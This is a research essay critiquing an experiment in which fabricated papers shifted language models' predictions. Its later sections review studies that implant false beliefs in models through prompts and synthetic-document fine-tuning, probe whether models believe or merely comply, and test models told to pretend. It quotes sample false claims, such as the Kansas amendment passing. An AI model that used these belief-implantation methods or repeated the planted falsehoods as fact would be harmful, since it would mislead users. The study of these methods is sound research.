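Both learners' predictions vary in the middle, where the null hypothesis is flat. If GPT-4o mini's full response were 0.38 points, its prediction for messages from mythical beings would rise by 0.29 points under averaging and by 0.20 under fading. At the endpoints, both learners show slightly less than the full effect, because the opposite finding still has a little influence there.

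The fading learner can come close to the null hypothesis if its similarity falls fast enough. At a rate of 3 instead of 0.5, the effect on statement 2 is only 0.05. So a flat middle is what an extremely cautious learner would produce, because it treats even very similar cases as unrelated. That much caution might be right for some subjects, but it isn't a neutral default.

The two learners make similar predictions along the row but very different ones away from it. An unrelated habit, such as eating cornflakes, could be at distance 20 from unicorn voices and 26 from dinosaur companions. The fading learner's prediction for it moves by only 0.00004. The averaging learner predicts +0.91, as if cornflakes were as good as unicorn voices, because its prediction depends only on which of the two findings is closer, not on whether either is close enough to be relevant. That would be a clear mistake,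 and it would be hard to detect from the seven statements alone.

### Category and similarity in language models

Pataranutaporn and colleagues would have a stronger case if language models relied only on resemblance. Rodriguez and colleagues tested whether they do by separating resemblance from category membership. They asked four small models questions such as "Given that birds are daxable, is it true that robins are daxable?" The word "daxable" means nothing, so the models couldn't have learned the answer. For each of 44 categories, half the questions were about members and half were about non-members, only some of which resembled the category. By a measure derived from human judgments, for instance, bees are more similar to birds (0.92) than penguins are (0.82), although only penguins are birds.

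The models mostly followed category membership. Across 4,032 pairs for each of two similarity measures, they leaned towards "yes" for members and "no" for non-members 79% to 90% of the time. Their average probability of "yes" was mostly above one half for members, even dissimilar ones, and rarely above it for non-members, even similar ones. The models were also more inclined to say "yes" to similar pairs. This inclination had a correlation of 0.59 to 0.68 with human-derived similarity, and 0.26 to 0.42 with a measure based on how people use the words in text.

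Rodriguez and colleagues then searched the models' internal activity for a part that represents whether one thing is a kind of another. They replaced that part with the corresponding activity from a different question and checked whether the answer changed as expected. With the human-derived measure, it did for 80% to 85% of an ordinary mix of pairs, but for only 63% to 67% when the pairs were all dissimilar members or similar non-members, where category and similarity conflict. The models apparently don't fully separate category membership from similarity.

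People also let similarity influence their judgment when only category membership should matter. In an experiment by the psychologist Steven Sloman that inspired this work, people were more willing to extend a property of all birds to robins than to penguins, though they agreed that penguins are birds. If all birds have the property, penguins must have it, so the hesitation is a mistake. A model that resembles people may therefore still be reasoning badly. But we can't conclude from an effect of similarity alone that a model lacks conceptual understanding, unless we are willing to say the same about people.

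There is better evidence of shallow reasoning in some older models. Misra, Ettinger and Mahowald (2024), in *Experimental Contexts Can Facilitate Robust Semantic Property Inference in Language Models*, gave 12 models short puzzles like this one: a wug is a beaver, a dax is a gorilla, so which of them has a flat tail? Without worked examples, the models on average did no better than guessing, which gets half the puzzles right. With up to six examples in the prompt, most got much better at judging which sentence was more likely, "a wug has a flat tail" or "a dax has a flat tail". Many did about as well as when the sentences named beavers and gorillas directly.

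However, in each set of examples, the right answer was always the creature mentioned first or always the one mentioned last. When Misra and colleagues asked directly which creature had the flat tail, many of the models chose the creature in that same position, whatever the animals were. GPT-2 XL and the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 were among the worst affected. Four models with further training to follow instructions did better than chance throughout, although one of them, OLMo-7B-Instruct, still tended to choose the creature mentioned first even when the right answer in every example was the one mentioned last.

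So a model can seem to reason about meaning when it is following something much cruder. The fake-papers experiment partly guards against this, because its reversed arm switched the findings and the gradient switched too. A fixed preference for whichever habit the papers mention first wouldn't produce that switch.

The most recent experiment tests whether models can learn which things belong together without being told. In *Latent Taxonomies*, Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues (2026) invented eight entities with meaningless names and arranged them in a family tree. Entities on the same branch shared properties, which also had meaningless names. The researchers mixed sentences about the entities into the ordinary training text of Pythia and OLMo 2, two families of open models, for 5,000 training steps. The text never described the tree itself. The researchers then took a property that had appeared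 with only one entity and measured the probability the models gave it for that entity's closest relative. They compared this with the probability of properties that belonged to entities on other branches.

The models extended the property more readily to the close relative. When Sobotka and colleagues removed the shared properties from the training text, leaving nothing to indicate which entities were related, the difference disappeared. The names were nonsense, so the models can't have relied on the words' existing meanings. They learned the categories from facts about the entities, which is at least part of what we normally mean by having a concept.

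A later test by Sobotka and colleagues was closer to the fake papers. They trained two models of about a billion parameters on the shared properties alone and introduced new properties only in the prompt. The models still generalised the new properties along the family tree. When the prompt grouped the entities differently, the models gradually switched to the new grouping as the number of examples grew. The unicorn papers don't contain a new grouping, so a model that reads them has to rely on the categories it learned in training.

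It is unclear how much of this applies to today's leading models. The largest model in Sobotka and colleagues' experiments had 7 billion parameters, and larger models generalised less than smaller ones when given the same training text. The researchers suspect that large models memorise individual facts so quickly that they rely less on categories. They also cite an earlier comparison by Han and others, which found broadly human-like patterns in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 when the facts were in the prompt.

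### When spread is an error

Extending a finding is clearly wrong if the model doesn't account for a difference that the information available to it shows is important. Suppose a model's prompt includes a finding that cash grants make poor families more satisfied with their lives, and the model predicts the same gain from cash loans. The phrases and the programs are similar, but borrowers have to repay the money. Pataranutaporn and colleagues worry about this kind of mistake, and their examples of education and unemployment may well be cases of it.

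The fake-papers experiment can hardly detect mistaken generalisation. There are no facts about how unicorn voices differ from the messages of other mythical beings, so a model that generalises between them isn't overlooking any. The researchers invented the habits, which ensured that the models' responses came from the papers but also removed the knowledge that could have shown a response to be wrong. The clearest exception is "Speak to house plants", which is next to "Speak with household objects" in the origami row. Plenty of people talk to their plants, so a model that lowered its prediction as much for them as for people who talk to household objects would be giving a fake paper too much weight.

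A model can also extend a finding further than the evidence supports, even if no one knows of a relevant difference between the cases. If it raised its prediction as much for messages from mythical beings as for unicorn voices, it would fail to account for the chance that the benefit is specific to unicorns. The same would be true if it kept the higher prediction after being given another paper in which messages from other mythical beings had no effect. We should expect a reader who believes the papers to raise their prediction less for similar habits than for the one studied, and less still as the resemblance weakens.

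## What can the shape of the curve prove?

The predictions of GPT-4o mini and Gemma sloped roughly as we would expect from a reader who gave the fake papers reasonable weight. But other ways of using the papers, some much cruder, would produce the same slope.

### Separating the findings from the rest of the text

The reversed arm makes it possible to split the papers' effect on any one statement into two parts. The *content effect* switches direction when the finding does. The *shared effect* is the same whichever way the finding points, and it could arise because the prompt is longer or because it mentions unicorns at all. Let O, R and P be a model's average predictions for one statement in the original, reversed and placebo arms. With *c* for the content effect and *s* for the shared effect,

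O = P + *s* + *c*

R = P + *s* − *c*

Subtracting one line from the other leaves only *c*, and adding them cancels it:

*c* = (O − R)/2

*s* = (O + R)/2 − P

Suppose the average prediction for people who listen to unicorn voices is 7.4 with the original papers, 6.6 with the reversed ones and 7.1 with the placebo papers. The content effect is then 0.4 and the shared effect is 7.0 − 7.1 = −0.1. If we only compared each arm with the placebo, we would see a rise of 0.3 and a fall of 0.5, as if the model responded more strongly to negative findings than to positive ones. Separating the content and shared effects suggests another explanation, in which the model responds equally to both kinds of findings and any paper about unicorns lowers the score slightly.

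We can't tell from the arithmetic which explanation is right, because a model that really did react more to bad news would give the same three numbers. The shared effect is therefore hard to interpret. The content effect, (O − R)/2, is easier to interpret because it is the average size of the two responses under either explanation. It is also more precise than O − P, with half the margin of error if the averages in the three arms have independent random errors of the same size.

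A clear content effect at an intermediate statement means the direction of the fabricated findings changed an answer about a habit the papers never mention. Pataranutaporn and colleagues report good evidence of this for GPT-4o mini and Gemma, whose gradients reversed when the findings did. However, the reversed arm switches both of a row's findings at once, so it doesn't show which of them changed the answer. A model might raise its prediction for messages from mythical beings because the papers say unicorn voices are good, or because they say dinosaur companions are bad and the messages are unlike those companions.

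### How an average can hide steps

The published curves are averages over four scenarios, and an average can be smooth even if none of the individual curves is. Suppose a model ignores degrees of resemblance and gives each statement the full effect, +1 or −1, of whichever endpoint seems to belong to the same group. If the boundary between the groups falls in a different place in each scenario, the average could still change gradually.

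| Boundary | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After statement 2 | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| After statement 3 | +1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| After statement 4 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| After statement 5 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| **Average** | **+1** | **+1** | **+0.5** | **0** | **−0.5** | **−1** | **−1** |

Each scenario has one abrupt drop, but the average across scenarios declines steadily through the middle. The study's regression pools the scenarios in much the same way. Its γ term accounts for predictions being higher or lower overall in some scenarios, but not for the papers' effect dropping at different statements in different scenarios.

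Such a boundary could fall at several places in the real rows. In the moondust scenario, the statements change from clothing to food and drink after statement 3. The origami scenario has four statements about paper objects, then one about a moving ceramic and two about speaking to plants and household objects. The laughing-car scenario moves from things people ride to things in a garden after statement 3, and the unicorn scenario moves from hearing and sensing creatures to keeping company with them after statement 4. A model that split the rows at these places would have an average curve of 1, 1, 1, 0, −1, −1, −1, which is flat at both ends and steep in the middle. Pataranutaporn and colleagues describe a smooth change across the row, which counts against this split but doesn't rule out boundaries in less obvious places, or boundaries that vary from one prompt to the next.

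Each point on the curve is also an average over hundreds of profiles, which could hide boundaries that vary between prompts. If the rise at statement 2 is three quarters as large as the rise at statement 1, the model may have given the finding slightly less weight for everybody, or it may have treated the two habits as identical for three quarters of the people and ignored the papers for the rest. Separate curves for each scenario wouldn't distinguish these possibilities. Individual answers might, but a whole-number score is too coarse to show a shift of a third of a point. With open models such as Gemma and Llama, researchers could instead record the probability the model gives each possible score.

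Psychologists have known about this problem since at least the 1950s, when William Estes warned that infinitely many sets of individual learning curves could produce the same average. *One Giant Leap for Categorizers* applies the warning to people who are learning to sort objects by a rule. If each person discovers the rule suddenly but at a different time, the group's average accuracy still rises gradually.

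Something similar happens when language models are trained. In *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tracked models' prediction error on individual tokens during training. The average error fell along a smooth curve, but the error on a single token typically stayed level, dropped within a short stretch of training and then levelled off again.

Abrupt boundaries are plausible in a trained model too. People are better at telling apart two speech sounds from different categories than two equally different sounds from the same category, an effect called *categorical perception*. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) reports a related distortion in models' internal representations of numbers where the number of digits increases, such as between 99 and 100.

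Whether the models' curves are slopes or steps affects how we should judge the models. We would expect a slope from a reader who allows for the chance that a finding doesn't carry over. A model that sorts statements into two groups makes no such allowance, and gives a pet dragon the full effect it gives the dinosaur. Sorting would also fit badly with the researchers' claim that models follow closeness in language, because two statements on either side of the boundary can be closer in language to each other than to the rest of their own groups.

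### Four scenarios and hundreds of profiles

Hundreds of profiles per statement make the averages for these four scenarios quite precise. But Pataranutaporn and colleagues draw a conclusion about how language models generalise from a sample of only four scenarios. Treating a few test items as though they were the whole population of interest is called the *stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, which Herbert Clark described in 1973 for experiments on language. *Can We Count on LLMs?* (2024) applies the idea to claims about GPT-4 and defines the fallacy as "assuming that certain details don't matter when in fact they do".

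Westfall, Nichols and Yarkoni (2017), in *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI*, imagine a brain-scanning study with two possible titles. In one, a brain region responds more strongly to "chair", "house" and "tree" than to "run", "pay" and "speak". In the other, it responds more strongly to nouns than to verbs. Most researchers would prefer the second title, but the usual analysis supports only the first. In simulations where the stimuli differed, allowing for those differences shrank the standardized effects by 17% to 81%, and by the most when there were many participants and few stimuli. The most lopsided simulation had 64 participants and 16 stimuli, which is far less lopsided than 300 profiles and four scenarios.

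A rough calculation shows why extra profiles can't make up for missing scenarios. Suppose the papers' true effect on statement 2 varies between scenarios with a standard deviation of 0.2 points, which is an invented figure. Suppose also that individual predictions vary as much as GPT-4o mini's did on ordinary profiles, with a standard deviation of 1.27. With *m* scenarios and *n* profiles in each, the standard error of the average difference between two arms is

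√(0.2²/*m* + 2 × 1.27²/(*mn*))

| Scenarios | Profiles in each | Standard error | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 300 | 0.11 | ±0.36 |
| 4 | 3,000 | 0.10 | ±0.32 |
| 40 | 30 | 0.06 | ±0.12 |

Using ten times as many profiles barely reduces the margin, because the first term stays the same. Using forty scenarios with 30 profiles each cuts the margin by two thirds and takes no more prompts than the original design. With only four scenarios, the margin is 3.18 standard errors instead of the usual two or so, because four values give a poor estimate of how much scenarios vary. An analysis that ignored this variation would report a margin of ±0.10, which would be right for these four scenarios but much too small for a claim about invented habits in general.

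The researchers clustered their standard errors by individual, which allows for differences between people but not between scenarios. The usual remedy is a *mixed-effects model*, which treats the scenarios as a random sample from a larger set. *How to Run Linear Mixed Effects Analysis for Pairwise Comparisons?* recommends one whenever a conclusion is meant to hold for new stimuli as well as new participants. But four scenarios are too few to show much about a larger set, whatever statistical model is used. If each scenario were equally likely to slope either way, all four would slope in the expected direction one time in 16 by chance. The size of the slopes would add evidence, and so would repeating the experiment with new scenarios, but testing more language models on the same four would not.

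The four scenarios are also all whimsical. Forty more rows about moondust and mushrooms would give a better idea of how models treat whimsical habits, but little evidence of how they treat findings in medicine or economics.

### Between two findings

Pataranutaporn and colleagues describe their results as "semantic interpolation" but conclude that models "extrapolate along semantic associations". Interpolation means estimating values between known points, and extrapolation means estimating beyond them. All five intermediate statements lie between two habits that the fabricated papers cover, so the experiment tests only interpolation.

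Quite different ways of generalising can look the same between two known cases. In *Is Generalization General?*, Lee, Wills and Schlegelmilch (2026) taught people about imaginary minerals, shown on a screen as grey squares. One shade went with a made-up outcome called Agog, and a lighter or darker one didn't. The researchers then asked about eight shades, including two lighter and two darker than both of the shades people had learned about.

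Most people seemed to follow a rule such as "the lighter the mineral, the more likely Agog is", and their ratings stayed high or kept rising beyond the shade they had learned. A minority apparently relied on similarity to that shade, so their ratings fell again on its far side. In the first experiment, 34 of the 265 people whose pattern was clear belonged to this minority. Lee and colleagues' statistical model could describe both groups with the same type of curve between the two learned shades, and the groups differed only outside that range. The fake-papers experiment has no statements outside the equivalent range.

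When animals learn that one stimulus brings a reward and a similar one doesn't, they often respond most strongly to a stimulus they have never met, slightly further from the unrewarded one than the rewarded stimulus is. *Rule-based generalization and peak shift in the presence of simple relational rules* (Lee and Livesey, 2018) describes this effect, called *peak shift*. A language model with the same tendency might predict more satisfaction from some other habit than from listening to unicorn voices, if that habit were even less like keeping a dinosaur. No paper supports that, though, and a row that ends at unicorn voices can't reveal it.

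The wording of the question can also change the curve. In Lee and colleagues' first experiment, the pattern that suggests similarity was more common when people answered a question about a single outcome than when they compared two, a difference of about 20%. A model might likewise produce one curve when it scores people one at a time and another when it chooses which of two people is more satisfied.

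Giving a model only one finding would remove much of this ambiguity. If the papers covered only unicorn voices, a learner whose response fades with distance would predict roughly 1, 0.61, 0.37, 0.22, 0.14, 0.08 and 0.05 of the full effect along the row. A learner that averages the available findings by similarity would have only one to average, so it would make the obvious mistake of predicting the full effect for every statement.

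### What counts as close

The order of the statements in each row comes from a single embedding model, OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large. It was a sensible choice, but embedding models often judge similarity differently from people. Li, Groos and Bent (2026), in *Aligned Machine*, showed 115 people two pairs of words or pictures at a time and asked which pair was more alike. The people's choices only partly agreed with those of 12 embedding models, including text-embedding-3-large. The test was hard because the researchers paired the words at random. Many of the choices were therefore between two pairs of words with little in common, and people don't always agree with each other about those.

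Embedding models also differ in which documents they rank as closest to a query. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2024) compared the top ten documents from different models. On the largest collection, the overlap between text-embedding-3-large and the model most like it was 0.18 (the number of documents on both lists divided by the number on at least one), or about three documents in common. On smaller collections, the overlap reached about 0.6, or seven or eight documents.

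Llama's shallow, erratic gradient may partly reflect this. If Llama treats talking paper mobiles as closer to speaking household objects than OpenAI's embedding does, its curve will have a bump even if it generalises smoothly by its own measure of similarity. Researchers could check by ordering the statements in several ways, such as by other embedding models, ratings from people and ratings from the tested model itself. They could also plot the papers' effect against the measured distance instead of the statement's position in the row, since neighbouring statements aren't equally far apart.

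Another problem is that texts with similar meanings often use the same words. Unlike the first two unicorn statements, other neighbors share words. "Speak to house plants" comes just before "Speak with household objects", and a plant that sings rock music comes just before a family of singing mushrooms. "Wear only clothes made of moondust" is followed by "Dress in clothing made from stardust particles", which is almost a paraphrase. If a model's prediction changes for these neighbors, we can't tell whether the change comes from the shared words or the similar meaning.

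Words strongly influence the internal activity of language models. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) compared the activity that pairs of words produced in nine models, the largest with 70 billion parameters. The activity was more alike for the same word used in two senses than for two different words with the same meaning.

Embeddings have a similar weakness, because they can place two statements close together based on their wording even when a small difference changes the meaning. In *SAGE*, Goel, Lee and Ramchandran (2025) made superficial changes to documents, such as typos and synonyms, and changes that altered the meaning, such as adding a negation. A good measure should rate the superficially changed version as closest to the original, followed by a summary and then the version with a different meaning. Text-embedding-3-large produced this order for only 24% of the documents, compared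 with 33% for Levenshtein distance, which counts changed characters.

### Why Claude's result doesn't show localisation

Claude 3.5 Haiku's predictions didn't change significantly at the endpoints, so they don't show a localised effect. The lack of a significant change in the middle isn't evidence that there was no effect there, because a test can miss a real effect if the data are too noisy. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026), a paper on claims that a compressed model is as good as the original, sets this rule in advance: "we will not interpret failure to reject a difference as equivalence".

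*Equivalence testing* is the standard way to show that an effect is negligible. The researcher first chooses a margin, *m*, below which an effect would be too small to matter. One test then checks whether the data rule out an effect of *m* or more, and another checks whether they rule out an effect of −*m* or less. If the data rule out both, the researcher concludes that the effect lies between −*m* and *m*. At the usual 5% level, this is the same as checking that the whole 90% confidence interval lies between −*m* and *m*.

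Suppose the original papers raised Claude's predictions for messages from mythical beings by an average of 0.05 points, and the margin is 0.1 points. That margin is about a quarter of a full response, which would be 0.41 points on Claude's scale. With 1,200 predictions in each arm, the standard error is about 0.056 points.

- An ordinary test finds no significant effect, because the 95% interval runs from −0.06 to 0.16 and includes zero.
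- The equivalence test fails too, because the 90% interval runs from −0.04 to 0.14 and extends past 0.1.

So these data would show neither that the papers had an effect nor that any effect was negligible. If each arm had only 400 predictions, the number given in the preprint's results, the interval would extend 0.16 points either way, so the equivalence test would fail even if the measured effect were exactly zero.

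The conclusion depends heavily on the margin. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) uses 3 points on a 100-point scale, about 0.2 standard deviations of the scores. That may be reasonable for translation quality, but it would be far too wide for the fake papers. The effect reported in the fake papers is 0.3 standard deviations, so a model could apply two thirds of it to an unmentioned habit and still count as unaffected.

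A researcher can avoid choosing a margin by reporting the smallest one the data support. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) does this in a study of whether models can report on their own computations. In the example with 1,200 predictions, a researcher could say that any rise in Claude's prediction is probably smaller than 0.14 points. This is more informative than "not significant", and readers can decide whether 0.14 points is small.

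Showing that an effect is negligible usually takes a lot of data. If the papers had no effect on Claude's prediction, an experiment would need about 3,150 predictions per arm for an 80% chance of passing the test with a margin of 0.1. Using the content effect, (O − R)/2, instead of the difference from the placebo arm halves the standard error for the same number of predictions, so about 790 per arm would be enough. Using the same profiles in every arm could reduce the number further, because differences between people would partly cancel out.

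Testing the statements one at a time can also miss a weak gradient. Suppose the papers' effect on Claude fell evenly from +0.1 points at statement 1 to −0.1 at statement 7. With 1,200 predictions per arm, the largest of these effects would be 1.8 standard errors from zero, so no single statement would reach the usual 1.96 threshold. But if the errors were independent, the slope of a line fitted through all seven would be 3.2 standard errors from zero. Claude's predictions shifted in the direction of the findings, and they shifted the opposite way in the reversed arm, so a small but real gradient is quite possible.

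### A better test

A better experiment would start with one finding and state its cause in the prompt. There would then be a right answer about how far the finding should extend to similar cases, which the original habits lack.

For example, a fake paper could report that people who drink moss tea at bedtime are more satisfied with their lives, but only because the tea raises their level of veltrin, an invented hormone. A separate fact sheet, which the model receives in every arm, would state that drinking moss tea and sleeping beside a copper bell both raise veltrin, while handling the tea has no effect on it. The fact sheet wouldn't mention life satisfaction. The model would then predict the life satisfaction of people with different habits.

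| Habit | Wording close to the finding? | Raises veltrin? | Model that follows wording | Model that follows the cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drinks moss tea at bedtime | yes | yes | rises | rises |
| Waters the garden with moss tea at bedtime | yes | no | rises | no change |
| Sleeps beside a copper bell | no | yes | no change | rises |
| Wears odd socks on Mondays | no | no | no change | no change |

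The two middle rows separate explanations that the original experiment can't tell apart. The complaint about surface similarity is justified if the prediction rises for the garden but not for the bell. If it rises for the bell but not for the garden, the model has extended the finding to a differently worded case for a good reason. Many models would probably do both to some degree, and the sizes of the two changes would show how much of each.

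Research on embeddings has used such pairs before. *VISLA Benchmark* (2024) uses sets of three sentences. Two mean the same thing in different words, and the third means the opposite in nearly the same words.

The same experiment could include a series of habits that get gradually less like drinking moss tea and end with an unrelated one, such as wearing odd socks. Including the unrelated habit would show whether a model applies the finding to everything. In a version with two opposite findings, the series should also extend beyond both, to check for peak shift and for rules such as "the more magical, the better".

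The researchers would need many such scenarios, ideally written by people who don't know what result to expect, and should publish a curve for each. They could then classify each curve as a slope or a step, much as Lee and colleagues did for individual people. Thirty profiles per scenario are enough for a good overall average but leave the individual curves very noisy. With 300 profiles, the standard error of the content effect at each statement would be about 0.05 points for a model like GPT-4o mini, so a sudden drop of 0.38 points would be easy to see.

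Forty scenarios with seven statements each, 300 profiles and three arms come to 252,000 prompts per model. That is about four times the 64,000 profiles that Pataranutaporn and colleagues gave each model in the main part of their study, so the experiment would be large but feasible. It would still measure only the models' answers, and a model could score equally well whether it believed the moss-tea paper or only played along with it.

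## Did the models believe the papers or go along with them?

A model that raises its prediction after reading the unicorn papers may now treat their finding as true (*belief*). Or it may have inferred that whoever supplied the papers wants them used, and answered accordingly (*compliance*).

The experiment requires some pretence even without the papers. Nobody has a dinosaur companion, so a model that predicts how satisfied someone with one would be has already accepted a false premise in every arm, including the control. It could then easily treat the papers as part of the same fiction.

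The spread to intermediate statements means something different if the model is only complying. If the model believes the papers, its higher prediction for messages from mythical beings is an inference about the world, and we can ask whether the evidence supports it. A complying model is instead guessing how far the premises of an exercise extend. Pataranutaporn and colleagues worry that models treat similar wording as if it meant the same thing, but a model could make that guess without making this mistake.

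Someone who pastes a bad study into a chatbot gets a distorted answer whether the model believes the study or only goes along with it. But a model that is only going along may still be able to identify the study as bad if asked.

### Demand characteristics

Around 1960 the psychiatrist Martin Orne wanted to know whether hypnotists have more control over people than ordinary experimenters do. He needed a task that people would refuse without hypnosis, and he couldn't find one. Orne (1962), in *On the social psychology of the psychological experiment*, describes volunteers who each got about 2,000 sheets of random digits, with 224 additions on each sheet. The experimenter took away their watches, told them to keep working and left. After five and a half hours the experimenter gave up. In another version, volunteers had to tear each finished sheet into at least 32 pieces before starting the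 next, and they still went on for several hours. Afterwards they said it must have been an endurance test or something similar. The groups had only three or four people each, so this evidence is largely anecdotal.

Orne thought that volunteers want the study to succeed, so they look for its purpose and behave as a "good subject" would. He called the cues that reveal the purpose *demand characteristics*. They include rumors about the research, the experimenter's manner and the procedure itself. Orne believed that people mostly respond to these cues without meaning to. In one of his studies, the expected effect appeared only in people who could state the experimenter's hypothesis.

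A language model can therefore comply without anything like a decision to deceive. Companies train models to follow instructions and to use the documents people give them, and this training may be enough to produce compliance. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) adds the complication that models' training data describe many famous experiments and their results. In one of these, by Solomon Asch, people judged the lengths of lines after several of the experimenter's accomplices had all given the same wrong answer. A language model that agrees with the accomplices may be susceptible to social pressure, or it may have recognised the experiment and produced the response expected of a subject.

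The unicorn experiment was new, so no model could have recognised it, but its demand characteristics were strong. The model gets several papers about listening to unicorn voices, then a profile of a person who listens to unicorn voices. It is hard to think of a reason to include those papers except to have the model use them.

The study's controls don't remove this cue. The placebo papers contain no hint about the answer, and the reversed papers reverse the hint along with the finding. A purely compliant model would produce a gradient in the original arm, the opposite gradient in the reversed arm and none in the placebo arm, and so would a model that believed every paper. GPT-4o mini and Gemma 3 27B both produced this pattern.

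Orne remarks that even the dullest student who takes the same test before and after some treatment will realise that the experimenter expects a change. The models lacked this common cue because each request contained only one arm of the experiment, so they had no earlier answer to change.

Orne also suspected that people who see too clearly what an experimenter wants may "lean over backwards to be honest". Claude 3.5 Haiku could have responded weakly for a similar reason, if it detected an artificial set-up and discounted the papers. It could equally have found the papers unconvincing without detecting the set-up, or given them little weight next to the dozens of other details in the profile.

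### Three tests of belief

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tried to measure how deeply a language model believes a false claim. Most of their experiments used Llama 3.3 70B, which was also one of the four models in the unicorn experiment. They wrote 24 claims, each with several paragraphs of supporting detail:

- Nine were egregiously false, such as that bakers should heat their ovens to 450 °F for cakes (the usual temperature is 350 °F).
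- Five were subtler technical falsehoods, such as that young children dream only in black and white.
- Five were about invented events from before the model's training data ended, and five about events from after that.

The researchers compared ways to get the model to accept a claim. For prompting, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 20 system prompts (instructions that come before a conversation), each meant to be as convincing as possible, and the researchers used the most effective one. For *synthetic document fine-tuning*, they trained the model further on 40,000 generated documents that treat the claim as true (about 20 million tokens), mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. They also tried editing particular weights directly, which mostly failed.

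They tested for belief by checking whether the model uses the claim in related tasks, whether it keeps to the claim when challenged, and whether its internal activity resembles its activity for true statements.

| Test | Claim in the prompt | Claim trained into the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Practical tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven | used, except for egregious claims | used, except for egregious claims |
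| Rough estimates, such as a bakery's maintenance budget | used | used |
| Message asking the model what it really believes | large drop | slight drop |
| Request to find the error in a text that states the claim | often found | usually missed, except for the least plausible claims |
| Four-turn debate with another model | often abandoned | mostly kept |
| Standard probe of internal activity | mostly looks true | mostly looks true |
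| Stricter probe | looks false | looks false, except for the most plausible claims |

**Use in related tasks.** False claims in the prompt affected answers to quite distant questions. One claim was that financial traders unconsciously favor prices that fit the Fibonacci sequence. With this in its prompt, Llama recommended psychology courses for finance students and cited the made-up research. When asked to estimate the tuition revenue of certain graduate programs, it named the same effect as a reason for their growth. By this test alone, prompting seems to produce belief about as well as training does.

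**Resistance to challenge.** In August 2022, 59% of Kansas voters rejected an amendment that would have removed abortion rights from the state's constitution. One of the false claims is that the amendment passed by 52% to 48%. With that claim in its prompt, Llama said the amendment had passed. When the researchers added a message telling Llama that it had just been trained on something false and asking it to answer according to what it actually believed, it said voters had rejected the amendment. They also showed Llama its own answer, described it as another model's work and asked what was false in it. Llama corrected the result and supplied the 59% figure. In the debate, Llama was slower to concede, and ended by admitting that its account was "problematic" without stating the true result. The model trained on the false documents maintained the false result in all three situations.

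Llama evidently had the true result in its weights the whole time, and the prompt changed only which result it gave.

However, these challenges have demand characteristics of their own. A message about false training gives the model new information, but also shows which answer the sender wants. A model that goes along with its system prompt might go along with the challenger instead. A milder variant is more informative because it only asked the model to scrutinise its knowledge before answering, without telling it that anything was false. Slocum and colleagues report that agreement with prompted claims still fell substantially, while agreement with trained-in claims hardly changed. Even this request suggests that something might be wrong, though without identifying what.

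Longer reasoning made little difference to claims that had been trained into a model. Qwen3-32B, a model built to reason at length, kept to such claims through as many as 1,200 tokens of reasoning, and it changed its position partway through in at most 10% of its answers.

**Internal activity.** While a model processes a statement, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, *h*. A *probe* is a simple formula that researchers fit to these numbers in order to read something off them. This one estimates the probability that a statement is true:

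*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*w* · *h* + *b*)))

The researchers used 200 simple statements about things like companies, artists and plants to choose the weights *w* and the constant *b* so that *p* was high for true statements and low for false ones. They then applied the probe to the 24 claims. It mostly classed the claims as true and the corresponding real facts as false, whether the claims had come from the prompt or from training.

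So the probe can classify a claim as true even if the model abandons that claim when questioned. The most likely explanation is that the probe detects what the model is treating as true in the current conversation. Consistent with this, the warning about false training lowered the probe's reading more for claims given in the prompt than for claims learned in training.

For the stricter test, the researchers trained a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, on 20 false claims and 20 true ones. They also included 20 facts that they gave it no extra training on. They fitted a probe on 59 of the 60 topics and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for every topic. The probe picked out most of the false claims. The only ones it missed were trained-in claims about recent events. It missed all those from after the model's original training data ended and three of the five from before. But this doesn't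 show that the model disbelieved the claims the probe detected. The probe relied partly on how surprising a claim sounded, which may reflect the style of the generated documents. It also relied on activity that normally accompanies hypothetical scenarios, such as putting a snail on the Moon.

These results make compliance more plausible for the unicorn papers, but the cases differ in two ways. First, most of the 24 claims contradict facts stored in the model's weights, so it has another answer available, whereas it has no stored facts about the happiness of people who hear unicorns. Second, the researchers gave the prompted claims as system prompts, which was the least effective way to present them. The unmodified Llama agreed with the same text far more when it was presented as a web search result, even though the contrary facts were in its weights. Research papers in a prompt may well have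 an effect somewhere between the two.

### Tendencies instead of beliefs

One reply is that a language model doesn't have crisp beliefs for a test to find, but many separate tendencies to answer in certain ways. These tendencies can conflict in a model, though they usually agree in a person who is convinced of something. Slocum and colleagues trained a model to accept an inverse cube law of gravity. It used the law to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when they asked it to criticise a text that stated it. There may be no fact about which of these responses shows what the model "really" believed.

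If this is right, a score on a belief test mainly predicts how the model will behave in situations like the test. At a minimum, a model shouldn't be able to pass the test by pretending, because then a pass is evidence only of pretending. Slocum and colleagues checked whether pretending was enough by telling Llama to "pretend" that each false claim was true. It scored well on open and multiple-choice questions about the claims, and poorly only when they also told it to scrutinise its reasoning.

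In a harder test, the researchers gave the model a reason to stop pretending by describing situations in which a wrong answer would cause real harm. For the subtle claims and the recent events, the pretending model now gave the false answer much less often than the trained one. The test works only if the model's reluctance to do harm is stronger than its willingness to play a role, which may not be true of every model or every kind of harm. A model may also avoid a dangerous answer out of caution, which tells us little about what it believes.

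On the other hand, these tests may make us unfairly suspicious. A pregnancy test is still good even though someone could fool it by adding hormones to the sample, and in ordinary use nobody tells a model to pretend. This defense is reasonable when the claims are realistic, but weaker for the unicorn papers, because a prompt full of earnest research on moondust clothing may work as an instruction to pretend even without the word "pretend".

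The satisfaction score is one of the easy tests. It is the model's answer to a direct question, with no challenge to the answer and no consequences for being wrong, so a model that was only pretending to believe the papers would pass.

### When the prompt contradicts what the model knows

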